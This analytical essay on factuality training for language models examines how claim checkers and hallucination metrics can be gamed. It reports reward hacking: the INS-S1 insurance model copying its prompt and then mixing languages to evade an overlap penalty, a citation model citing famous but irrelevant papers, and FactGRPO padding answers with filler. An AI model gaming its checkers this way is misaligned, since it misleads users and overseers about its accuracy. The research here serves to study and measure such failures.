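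The training reward in *Baichuan-M3* treated uncertain claims like refuted ones, but the final test counted an uncertain claim as only half an error. On that test, the trained medical model's hallucination rate was 3.5%, against about 3.8% for GPT-5.2-High. GPT-5.2-High would have had a slightly lower rate if an uncertain claim had counted as less than about 0.11 of an error, so the comparison depends partly on how heavily unconfirmed medical statements should count.

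Uncertain claims fell after factual training, perhaps because the model became more accurate or turned to better-documented facts. It may also have written more statements that lack the context to form a factual claim, which the Baichuan extractor discards before they reach the checker.

### Truthful and informative answers

Researchers had to decide how to score empty answers before they began training models on claim checkers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The paper defines an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. By this definition, a model that answered every question with "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful.

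Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness separately from truthfulness, according to whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. They loosely compared truthfulness to precision and informativeness to recall. Raters in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) also judged the two separately, so "I am not sure" counted as truthful but uninformative.

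With its default prompt, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 20.4% of the questions. A prompt telling it to be truthful raised this to 58.1%, the best result in the main comparison, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Most of the increase came from true but uninformative answers, which went from 2.2% to 36.7% of the total. For example, when asked for great investments with no risk at all, the model replied that it had no comment. Of the human participant's answers, 94% were true and 87% were both true and informative.

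These results come from changing the prompt without training the model, but they show how much a truthfulness score can improve while useful answers hardly become more common. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with 60 million parameters, was truthful on 58.0% of questions, but only 8.0% of its answers were both true and informative.

The raters also had rules for vague and qualified answers. "Voodoo dolls have many uses" received 0.2 out of 1 for informativeness. Declining to answer an answerable question received 0.1, but declining to name the winner of the 2032 election received 1, because nobody could know the answer.

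For truth, a qualified answer scored 0.8 if true and 0.2 if false, instead of 1 and 0. If an answer has probability p of being true, qualifying it gives an expected score of 0.2 + 0.6p, which is higher than p only when p is below one half, so hedging every answer was not a reliable way to raise the score. "No comment" still scored 1 for truth whatever the model knew, so only the informativeness score could discourage it.

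### Scoring ambiguous and vague statements

Evans and colleagues proposed a way to score ambiguous statements instead of discarding them. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. An evaluator would list the plausible readings, score each for accuracy from 0 to 1, and average the scores, weighted by how likely a listener is to choose each reading. If 90% of listeners take "biggest" to mean tallest, the statement scores 0.9.

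Each reading of a statement is weighted by the share of listeners who would take it that way, because the aim is to protect them from deception. A system therefore gets little credit for a true reading that few people would have had in mind. Suppose it writes that "many experts" rank Teixeira among the greatest fighters, when only a handful do. If 60% of readers take "many" to mean several and 40% take it to mean most, the statement scores 0.6.

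Some statements, such as "It will happen around 2pm", are vague without having distinct readings. Evans and colleagues would also score these between 0 and 1, for a looser kind of accuracy. This statement would presumably score higher if the event happened at 2:10 than if it happened at 3:00.

This approach penalizes misleading vagueness, but the size of the penalty depends on the formula used. Under the cubic penalty from the same paper, the statement about "many experts" would incur a penalty of only 0.4³, or 0.064, compared with 1 for a falsehood. An empty statement such as "voodoo dolls have many uses" would incur no penalty, because it is true on any reading. The method also needs an estimate of how listeners would understand each sentence, whereas an extractor such as VeriScore's writes out a single version of each claim.

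### A penalty for citing nothing

Some designers try to make avoidance costly in advance. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 student report from Stanford University, trained two small Llama models to cite real sources in medical answers. An automatic verifier looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. The reward was

R = (V − 2 × I)/N − 0.1 × (uncited sentences / all sentences)

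where V is the number of references the verifier found, I is the number it did not find, and N is the total. An answer with no references received −1. This was meant to stop the model from avoiding errors by citing nothing, and the small second term was meant to discourage unsourced sentences.

At the best point in training, the share of fabricated references in the larger model's answers had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of references per answer rose from 7.2 to 7.7, so the model did not improve by citing less. By the end of training, the fabricated share was back up to 79.7%. Goyal tested on only 40 questions, trained with a single random seed, and chose the best point using those same questions, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

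The penalty of −1 for citing nothing was too small to remove the incentive to do so. If a share v of an answer's references are real, the first term of the reward equals 3v − 2, which is above −1 only when v is more than one third. The starting model's average reward was −1.56 and the trained model's was −1.31, so a model that never cited anything would have outscored both. The penalty would remove this exploit only for a model with far fewer fabricated references, although Goyal writes that it does remove it. Answers without references were probably too rare in training for the model to learn to leave them out.

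The penalty for uncited sentences is also weak, since it can never exceed 0.1. An answer of 20 sentences with one real reference earns about 0.9, while an answer with a citation in every sentence earns 0.7 if nine of its ten references are real. Before training, the answers with a positive reward did cite few references, 2.5 on average. Goyal found that this average rose to 7.5 after training and took the rise as evidence against gaming, but the averages come from only about three answers before training and about four after.

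The trained model began to leave out DOIs, the permanent identifiers that make a reference easy to check by leading straight to the paper. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Many of the earlier DOIs pointed to the wrong paper, so leaving them out made the references less misleading as well as less specific. The model also cited famous papers more often. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, it cited well-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, because the reward depended on whether a paper existed, not on whether it was relevant.

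### Evidence from before and after training

The scoring rules clearly give models an incentive to be vague, but there is little direct evidence that factuality training makes them vaguer. Few studies count vague or hedged statements before and after training.

Goyal's report has one of the few counts of hedging. The larger model used 4.18 hedging phrases per 1,000 characters before training and 4.05 at its best point, while the smaller model rose from 4.26 to 4.73. These changes are small and go in opposite directions. They are also weak evidence about how rewards for factual claims affect hedging, because Goyal's reward checked only the references, and hedging the text around them did not increase it.

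*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compares ordinary supervised training with reinforcement learning that used a "conservative" reward model, designed not to overrate answers on unfamiliar subjects. As the questions became less familiar, the supervised model gave about as much detail as before but made more errors. In the sample answers, the model trained with the conservative reward became less informative instead. It still stated at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones, so much of the detail it left out was probably wrong.

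Researchers could compare the number of verifiable claims per sentence before and after training. Song and colleagues have already calculated this number for GPT-4's answers, and it was 2.08 for biographies, 0.92 for ordinary chatbot requests and 0.03 for fiction. If training lowered the number on a fixed set of questions, the model would be writing more text that the checker ignores. The measure would miss vague claims that the extractor still accepts, so a study would also need to rate how specific each claim was.

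### When a hedge is the right answer

A model with a 40% chance of being right about Teixeira's citizenship date has good reason to write "possibly in November 2020". The reader gets a date to check and a warning not to rely on it. A penalty for every hedge would push the model either to state the date as fact or to leave it out.

Evans and colleagues wanted to allow any statement made with suitably low confidence, even one that contradicts a consensus, partly because the consensus may be wrong. They noted that lower confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as a negligent falsehood, so a system could reduce its number of negligent falsehoods by adding caveats everywhere. They expected users to find this irritating and to prefer systems that used caveats sparingly, but that preference affects training only if the reward includes it.

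*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalises hedging more selectively. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption and checks the differences against the image. It treats a hedge as an error only when the image settles the matter. A second penalty then multiplies the reward by

exp(−c × max(0, n − f))

where n is the number of ambiguous phrases, such as "might be" or "A or B", and f is a free allowance that depends on the caption's length. If c were 0.1, three phrases over the allowance would cut the reward by 26%. A caption in which the judge finds no differences to check gets a neutral reward, because full marks would favour short, non-committal captions.

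With simpler rewards, in which the judge gave each caption a single overall score, the captions became much shorter and left out more facts, while the *ClaimDiff-RL* captions stayed longer. The comparison changed the whole reward, though, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hedging penalties.

This approach suits images because the model and the judge see the same picture. In a biography, the checker may find a date with a search tool that the model doesn't have, so the evidence is clear to the checker even though the model's uncertainty was justified. The free allowance doesn't solve this, since it depends on the length of the text and not on how much information the model has.

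A better test is whether a model's hedged claims are wrong more often than its plainly stated ones. If half of the hedged claims are false but only 5% of the others are, readers can use the hedges to decide which statements to double-check. If 20% of both are false, the hedges don't help with this. The comparison requires a checker that extracts hedged claims and records that they were hedged, rather than skipping them or removing words like "may have".

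## Does a lower measured error rate mean a more truthful model?

A model's measured error rate can fall because the model makes fewer false claims, or because the checker misses more of them. Let e be the true error rate, f the share of false claims that the checker accepts, and r the share of true claims that it rejects. The measured error rate per claim is then

m = e(1 − f) + (1 − e)r

The first term is the false claims the checker catches, and the second is the true claims it wrongly flags. Suppose e is 20%, f is 10% and r is 15%. Out of 100 claims, the checker catches 18 of the 20 false ones and wrongly flags 12 of the 80 true ones, so the measured error rate is 30%.

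A checker this inaccurate could still be a good guide if f and r never changed. Each percentage point off the true error rate would take 0.75 points off the measured rate, so a model with a lower measured rate would always be more truthful. But f and r are averages over the claims a model makes, and training changes those claims, so f and r can change too. The table shows three ways training could lower the measured rate from 30% to between 22% and 24%.

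| | True error rate (e) | False claims accepted (f) | True claims rejected (r) | Measured error rate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Fewer false claims | 10% | 10% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Better-documented claims | 20% | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| False claims that are harder to catch | 35% | 60% | 15% | 23.8% |

In the last row, the model has become much less truthful, but its score has improved almost as much as in the row where it halved its errors. An evaluator who corrected the new score using values of f and r carefully measured before training would estimate a true error rate of about 12%, when it is really 35%.

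The value of f can reach 60% without the checker getting worse. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of ordinary false claims but 90% of those that many websites repeat. If five in eight of the model's false claims are widely repeated, f is 60%. Training tends to increase the share of widely repeated false claims, because the checker usually rewards them as if they were true.

The checker also rejects a fraction r of true claims, so when r is 15%, even a model that never said anything false would have a measured error rate of 15%.

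### Conservative reward models

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* tests the hypothesis that accepting a false claim does more harm in training than rejecting a true one. The researchers wanted to train models on FActScore's labels, adding two points for each correct fact and subtracting three for each incorrect one. FActScore was too slow and expensive to run during training, so they used a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the score.

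If the labels were perfect, stating a claim would raise the expected reward whenever its chance of being true was above 60%. With imperfect labels, what matters is whether the chance of acceptance is above 60%. For a claim with probability p of being true, that chance is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

With f at 10% and r at 15%, a claim is worth making if p is above two thirds. With f at 60%, any claim with some chance of being true is worth making, so the model gains by guessing. A stricter checker, with f at 5% and r at 30%, raises the threshold to about 85%. The model then leaves out some claims that are probably true, but it gains nothing by making things up.

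A reward model is likely to overrate false claims if its training data include highly rated answers on subjects outside its knowledge. It can't verify those answers, so it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar material in general. The researchers saw this in a standard reward model trained on answers by GPT-3.5. They trained a "conservative" version on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model they also built the reward model from. Llama 2's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and got low scores, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar material low scores.

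In biographies, 47% of the claims were true after supervised training alone, 53% after reinforcement learning with the standard reward model, and 64% with the conservative one. For summaries of book and film plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The two reinforcement-learning models made about the same number of true claims, so the conservative version's higher percentages came from making fewer false ones.

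These percentages come from FActScore, which also labelled the reward models' training data. If FActScore marks a certain kind of false claim as true, the conservative reward model learns to do the same, and the final test counts the claim as true. The method guards against gaps in the reward model's knowledge but not against FActScore's mistakes.

### Five methods on the same model

Published gains from factuality training are hard to compare, because each paper uses its own starting model, test questions and metric. Amatya and colleagues therefore applied five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FLAME and FactAlign are offline methods that learn from answers scored in advance, while KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO use online reinforcement learning. FactGRPO is their name for Meta's method, which rewards smoothed precision, detail and relevance. FAITH estimates whether the model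 knows the answer to a question, writes the estimate into the prompt, and rewards the model for answering or refusing accordingly.

The four test sets were 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, all 817 from TruthfulQA, 495 requests for biographies and 253 fact-seeking instructions known as Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked the long ones. Amatya and colleagues also had a language model label each claim in the long answers as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt, then recalculated the scores without the irrelevant claims.

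| Training | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography precision, filtered | Biography F1@20, filtered | TruthfulQA correct | SimpleQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 41.6% | 3.4% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 | 42.4% | 3.2% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 | 43.5% | 3.2% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 | 40.3% | 3.2% |
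| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 | 23.1% | 5.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 | 17.0% | 4.9% |

Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's, both on biographies after filtering. One was FAITH's precision of 0.372. The FAITH model's biographies averaged about three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. Answers that short have no room for filler, so filtering hardly changed FAITH's precision, but it lowered the untrained model's from 0.351 to 0.283. However, FAITH's biographies contained only 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model, and FAITH's F1 was by far the lowest.

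FAITH gives short answers because its supervised stage trains on brief reference answers from trivia and other question sets. Biographies had already shrunk to three words by the end of that stage. On Alpaca-Fact, the model also gave many empty answers, which explains the gap noted earlier between its two precision scores. FAITH scores 0.101 and comes last if empty answers count as zero, but it scores 0.781 if they are left out, compared with 0.618 for the untrained model.

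The other significant gain was in F1, where FactGRPO scored 0.342 and the untrained model scored 0.325. Its significance depends on the recall target K, which Amatya and colleagues had set at 20, the median number of claims in an earlier batch of results. When they added a later FactGRPO run to the batch, the median rose to 23, and with K set to 23 the gain was no longer significant.

### What the reproduction can rule out

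The FactGRPO model appears less truthful than the untrained model on short questions, but almost all of the change was already there after the supervised stage, before the model had received any reward. Out of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the untrained model answered 34 correctly and 154 incorrectly, and declined the rest. The FactGRPO model answered 52 correctly and 534 incorrectly.

The same was true of the other methods. On short questions, the reward or preference training that followed the supervised stage changed accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. On long answers, it changed precision and F1 by less than three points, and none of these differences was significant. This training never produced a large fall in the measured error rate, so the study can't show whether such a fall makes a model more truthful.

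One reason is that Amatya and colleagues trained less than the original teams. Their FactGRPO run took 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its average reward hardly rose, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. They also trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, whereas the Meta team updated the whole model. They trained each method once, so the variation between runs is unknown. A larger model or longer training could give different results.

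Amatya and colleagues also tested each method in its original setting and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. Their retrained 70-billion-parameter FLAME model scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than a model trained with the standard pipeline, compared with a published gain of 5.6. FLAME's developers had also reported that the training did not make answers less helpful, with a win rate of 51.2% against the standard model. In the reproduction, the win rate was 37.7%, although Amatya and colleagues had to use their own reward models because the originals were unreleased.

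The model released by FactAlign's developers had the best result. On 190 prompts, it made 45.2 claims per answer, almost as many as its starting model's 46.0. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. The gain remained when the checker used a copy of Wikipedia instead of web search. The model clearly did not improve its score by saying less, but this test did not count filler claims and nobody checked these answers by hand. When Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model with FactAlign, without part of the original data, its score fell.

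### Filler under the FactGRPO reward

Some of the FactGRPO model's answers show how a reward for supported claims can go wrong. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for smoothed precision. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, and the answer scored 0.67.

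Both answers come from a first run that accidentally left out the relevance term. Even with that term, an off-topic answer with a smoothed precision of 0.93 would score higher than a relevant one with 0.80. Amatya and colleagues found that biographies with more filler claims tended to earn higher rewards in both the first run and the full one.

They report that 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contain filler and call this reward hacking. But 36% is the lowest figure among the trained models that write long answers, and the highest is about 46%. Filtering removed an average of 1.1 supported claims per biography from the FactGRPO model and 1.4 per biography from the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed slightly more from the FactGRPO model's answers (4.4) than from the untrained model's (4.0). Filler clearly raises the reward, but these numbers are poor evidence that the short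 training run taught the model to write more of it.

The filler counts are probably too high as well. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones, so nearly half of the claims it removed may have been relevant.

Amatya and colleagues also used each method's reward to score the other methods' answers, leaving out FAITH's one-word answers. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than the FLAME model's. FactGRPO's reward scored the FactGRPO model's answers highest, but only because every other model's answers failed its format check. A high score on one of these rewards therefore does not even reliably predict a high score on another.

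### How often the checker is wrong

The same hand-labelled sample gives an idea of how accurate VeriScore is. The two researchers labelled its 300 claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Where they agreed on whether the search results supported a claim, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected.

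These percentages give rough values for f and r if "true" means supported by the evidence. In the untrained model's biographies, VeriScore accepted 12.0 out of 27.6 claims on average. If the percentages from the sample apply there, it wrongly accepted about 0.4 of those 12 claims and wrongly rejected about 5.5 of the other 15.6. That makes f about 3% and r about 32%, and the share of unsupported claims would be 38% instead of the measured 57%. The estimate is rough because the sample mixed answers from six models and two test sets, and it leaves out the claims on which the two researchers disagreed, which were 22% of those both had rated.

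Because f is so low and r so high, training on VeriScore seems more likely to push a model towards well-documented facts than towards falsehoods that VeriScore misses. But the researchers judged each claim only by the evidence they were shown, not by their own knowledge. If a web page is wrong, both they and VeriScore would accept the false claim it supports. The sample also comes from models that the rewards had barely changed, and f could be much higher in a model trained long enough to learn what kinds of false claims VeriScore accepts.

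The measured error rate depends heavily on the evidence used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search, the untrained model's measured error rate, averaged over answers, rose from 65% to 86%. The claims were the same, so the whole increase came from the change in evidence. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO were slightly less precise than the untrained model when checked against web search, but more precise when checked against Wikipedia, significantly so for FactGRPO.

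Other choices matter almost as much. When VeriScore extracted claims from the same answers twice, it produced identical lists less than half the time. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as the judge of short answers changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%, although FactGRPO and FAITH remained far behind. K depends on which other models are in the comparison, and changing it can move F1 by more than 0.1 for the same answers. In an earlier round of scoring, the untrained model's biography F1 was 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. A gain of a few points on these measures means little unless every model went through exactly the same procedure.

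### A model that learned to copy its prompt

Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group saw a model exploit a hallucination detector during training. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes INS-S1, a family of models for insurance questions. Part of the training used scores from the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which checks whether a source document fully supports a summary of it.

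The team went through four versions of the reward:

| Version | What the reward added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A penalty for content that HHEM found unsupported | Copied text from the prompt word for word |
| 2 | A penalty for sharing too many word sequences with the prompt | Mixed Chinese and English, which got around the overlap check |
| 3 | A requirement to keep to one language | Fell into repetitive patterns |
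| 4 | A penalty for repetitive patterns | No further problem reported |

Copying from the document is an ideal strategy under the first version, because a document always supports its own text. Copied answers need not contain any false statements, and HHEM's score could not reveal the problem because HHEM was built to score such answers highly. Zhu and colleagues had to notice each new behavior some other way and then write a penalty for it.

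The paper reports an HHEM hallucination rate of 0.6% for the 32-billion-parameter INS-S1, against 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, the model it was trained from. But HHEM supplied both the training signal and the final score, so the result can't show whether the fourth version ended the gaming or the model developed a new habit that nobody had spotted. The paper also doesn't give the rate for each version, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement was lost when the model had to stop copying.

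A blind comparison on real customer queries provides somewhat more independent evidence. The larger INS-S1 model had a factuality rate of 92.5%, compared with 89.6% for a general model of the same size with the same final business training, and the two models' answers were about the same length. This suggests that the insurance training as a whole helped, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the HHEM reward, which was only one part of that training.

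A rate as low as 0.6% may also mean that the test is too easy. Vectara, the company behind HHEM, observed that models were clustering at the top of its original leaderboard, which made them hard to tell apart, so it replaced the test with a harder one.

### Real citations for unsupported claims

Error rates can differ greatly between easy and hard tests. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, note that models in the GPT-5 family reach error rates as low as around 1% on LongFact without searching the web. On their own benchmark, GPT-5 with reasoning and no search averaged 64.8%. The two tests count errors differently, since HalluHard requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim and then checks the source. It also asks specialised questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and follows each with two more.

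For each cited claim outside the programming questions, Fan and colleagues check whether the source exists, whether the model described it correctly, and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and described the benchmark's questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but it says that the reference answers should not change over time.

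The results for research questions show how much the second check adds:

| Model | Bad reference | Content not supported | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Web search removed most of the bad references for both models, but about half the time GPT-5.2 still made claims that its sources did not support. With a checker that only looked up references, the two search-enabled models would score almost equally, with GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. The checker would miss about 76% of the faulty claims by Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% of those by GPT-5.2. Goyal's training reward for medical citations used this kind of checker.

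Part of the difference between the two models may come from the kinds of sources they cite. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which exist mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from their search results. A model could therefore lower its measured error rate by learning to avoid research papers, even if they were the better sources for the question.

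Fan and colleagues built their checker to read whole documents, including PDFs, because SAFE uses only the short snippets that a search engine returns. A snippet can leave out the passage that supports a true claim, or contain an ambiguous phrase that seems to support a false one. On about 120 claims from ten answers, their checker agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 92.5% between the two annotators. The sample is too small to show which kinds of claim the checker and the annotators tend to disagree on.

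The benchmark scores at most five randomly chosen claims from each answer to keep models comparable. Fan and colleagues argue that this limit reduces the advantage of a model that makes fewer, less informative claims. The limit doesn't remove the reward for padding, because a random sample has the same expected error rate as the full answer.

A test with only one question per conversation would also miss errors that build up. On questions that required citations, the error rate rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again. In the programming conversations, the error rate fell over time, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower and left less room for mistakes.

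The error rate can depend on the kind of question even when the subject stays the same. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but little-known ones. The models usually declined to answer questions about the invented items but often made up details about the real ones. A developer who tested only on invented items would wrongly conclude that the model reliably declines questions it can't answer correctly.

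## Which kinds of Goodhart failure are these, and what does theory predict?

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know Goodhart's law in a later form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, while *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

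*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure stops tracking its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Training on a measured error rate can involve all four, and they need different remedies.

### Regressional, extremal and causal failures

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the goal plus some noise. Suppose a model writes ten equally accurate biographies and the checker makes random mistakes on each. The biography with the highest measured precision is the one that the checker's mistakes happened to favour most, so a developer who picks it gets one no more accurate than the rest.

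Gao and colleagues give a formula for this case. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, then on average

true gain = measured gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, a biography that scores 20 points above average is really about 10 points better. The true gain is smaller than it looks, but it never turns negative, so noise of this kind can't explain a model that gets worse as its score improves.

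Extremal Goodhart can explain that. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes it as optimisation that pushes a system outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. Among biographies with 20 to 50 claims, the one with higher factual precision may well be better. A biography with a single true claim has perfect precision and is nearly useless, but no ordinary sample would contain one, so nobody would see the correlation break down until training produced such biographies. *Embedded Agency* suggests that a designer can correct for regressional Goodhart with Bayesian statistics, but that the sharp change in extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate.

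In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Careful writers cite sources because they have read them, so citations tend to accompany accurate claims. But adding a citation to a finished sentence does not make it truer. In Goyal's experiment on medical references, the model learned to cite well-known papers that existed but were irrelevant to the question.

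Some failures have several causes. Filler raises precision by diluting errors, and a little of it may accompany good answers, since a clear biography includes obvious facts. An answer made only of filler is a case of extremal Goodhart.

### Surgeons who knew how they would be measured

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who understands the measure and games it. New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 2% risk of death and ten who each have a 15% risk, for an expected death rate of 3.3%. Refusing the ten high-risk patients lowers the expected rate to 2% without any improvement in surgery. A model can similarly raise its precision by leaving out its least certain claims.

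Both states adjusted the published rates for patients' recorded conditions, which should remove this advantage. But a surgeon may see risks that the records omit, or may not trust the adjustment. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania doctors, and 63% of the heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the sickest patients, while 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for them.

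The published numbers nevertheless improved. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that the risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national data from Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, to check whether surgeons were selecting healthier patients. They compared heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, using hospital care in the previous year to estimate how ill the surgical patients were. They concluded that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients. Patients and hospitals were also better matched, but on balance costs rose and outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest.

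Peterson and colleagues (1998) also used Medicare data but read the evidence differently. They found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally. They found no sign that New York's older patients were losing access to surgery, and the share who went to other states for it declined.

The studies disagree partly because they counted different patients. A death rate among people who had surgery can fall because surgeons improved or because they turned people away. Dranove and colleagues followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, so a surgeon could not improve the result by turning a patient away. Their study is stronger evidence on whether surgeons selected their patients, though it covers only the first few years of the reports. Counting every patient is like scoring a model on all questions instead of only those it attempts.

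### Does a trained model game the checker deliberately?

Some of the surgeons said that the reports had changed what they did. Reinforcement learning can change a language model's answers even if the model has no information about the checker. If padded answers happen to score well, padding can become more common without any plan, as antibiotic resistance does among bacteria.

When the developers of the insurance model INS-S1 penalised copying from the prompt, the model began to mix Chinese and English, which got around the test for copied text. Training could have produced this apparent countermove by rewarding a few mixed-language answers that had appeared by chance.

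Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their own experiments because their GPT-3-family models were not powerful enough for such strategies. They warned that more capable systems might manipulate their proxies, and that the trends they had measured might then no longer hold. Selection by reward is enough to explain the cases described so far. If a model changed its answers when told that a different checker, or none, would score them, that would be evidence of deliberate gaming. A habit that reward had merely reinforced should mostly persist whatever the model was told.

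The falsehoods can do harm even without intent. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" without reference to intention, as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no optimisation for truth. They warn that training on a signal such as clicks could produce optimised falsehoods without the developers knowing. A false claim that survives factuality training because the checker accepts it has also been selected for reward. It fits their definition less well, since the same training favours true claims, but it still misleads a reader who believes it.

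### Noisy and misspecified rewards

A useful test for any of these failures is whether the model would still gain if the checker labeled every claim correctly.

| Failure | Would an infallible checker remove the gain? |
|---|---|
| Repeating a falsehood found on many websites | Yes |
| Avoiding true claims with little online evidence | Yes |
| Padding with true filler | No |
| Giving one safe fact in place of a full answer | No |
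| Writing accurately about the wrong subject | No |

The first two are faults in the measurement, which a better checker would reduce. The other three come from a misspecified reward. If the formula leaves out usefulness, more accurate labels make the measurement more exact, but the reward still doesn't account for usefulness.

Research on imperfect checkers mostly deals with measurement faults. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that the checker accepts every wrong answer with the same probability ρ₀ and rejects every correct one with the same probability ρ₁. A designer who knows both rates can correct the reward. If R is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0, then

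(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

averages exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the updates point in the right direction on average.

Training may still work without a correction. In the theory of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the outcome depends on the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. Wrong answers die out if this difference is positive, with noise mainly slowing the process, and take over if it is negative. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the outcome also changed at zero.

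A factuality checker can favour true claims on average but still accept some kinds of false claim more often than true ones. In the earlier example, the checker accepts 85% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a difference of 25 points, so the theory would predict progress. But it accepts 90% of the false claims that many websites repeat, 5 points more than for true claims, so a model that can state either the truth or a popular misconception gets slightly more reward on average for the misconception. A model can learn to exploit errors that favour a recognisable kind of falsehood, but not random errors.

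Experiments disagree about which checker mistakes do more harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that a checker that accepts too much does more damage, per unit of corruption, than one that rejects too much. But it also cites an experiment on school mathematics in which randomly rejecting correct answers hurt more than randomly accepting wrong ones. In another experiment it cites, systematic errors in checking arithmetic had effects on training that ranged from a delay to a collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which would occur. A checker's overall accuracy is therefore a weak guide to the effect of training on it.

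### What a training log can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the case where reward rises while correctness falls in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checker is fixed, scores each answer 1 or 0, and accepts every correct answer along with some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the model is correct p(1 − q) of the time. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward rises by ten percentage points, but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%.

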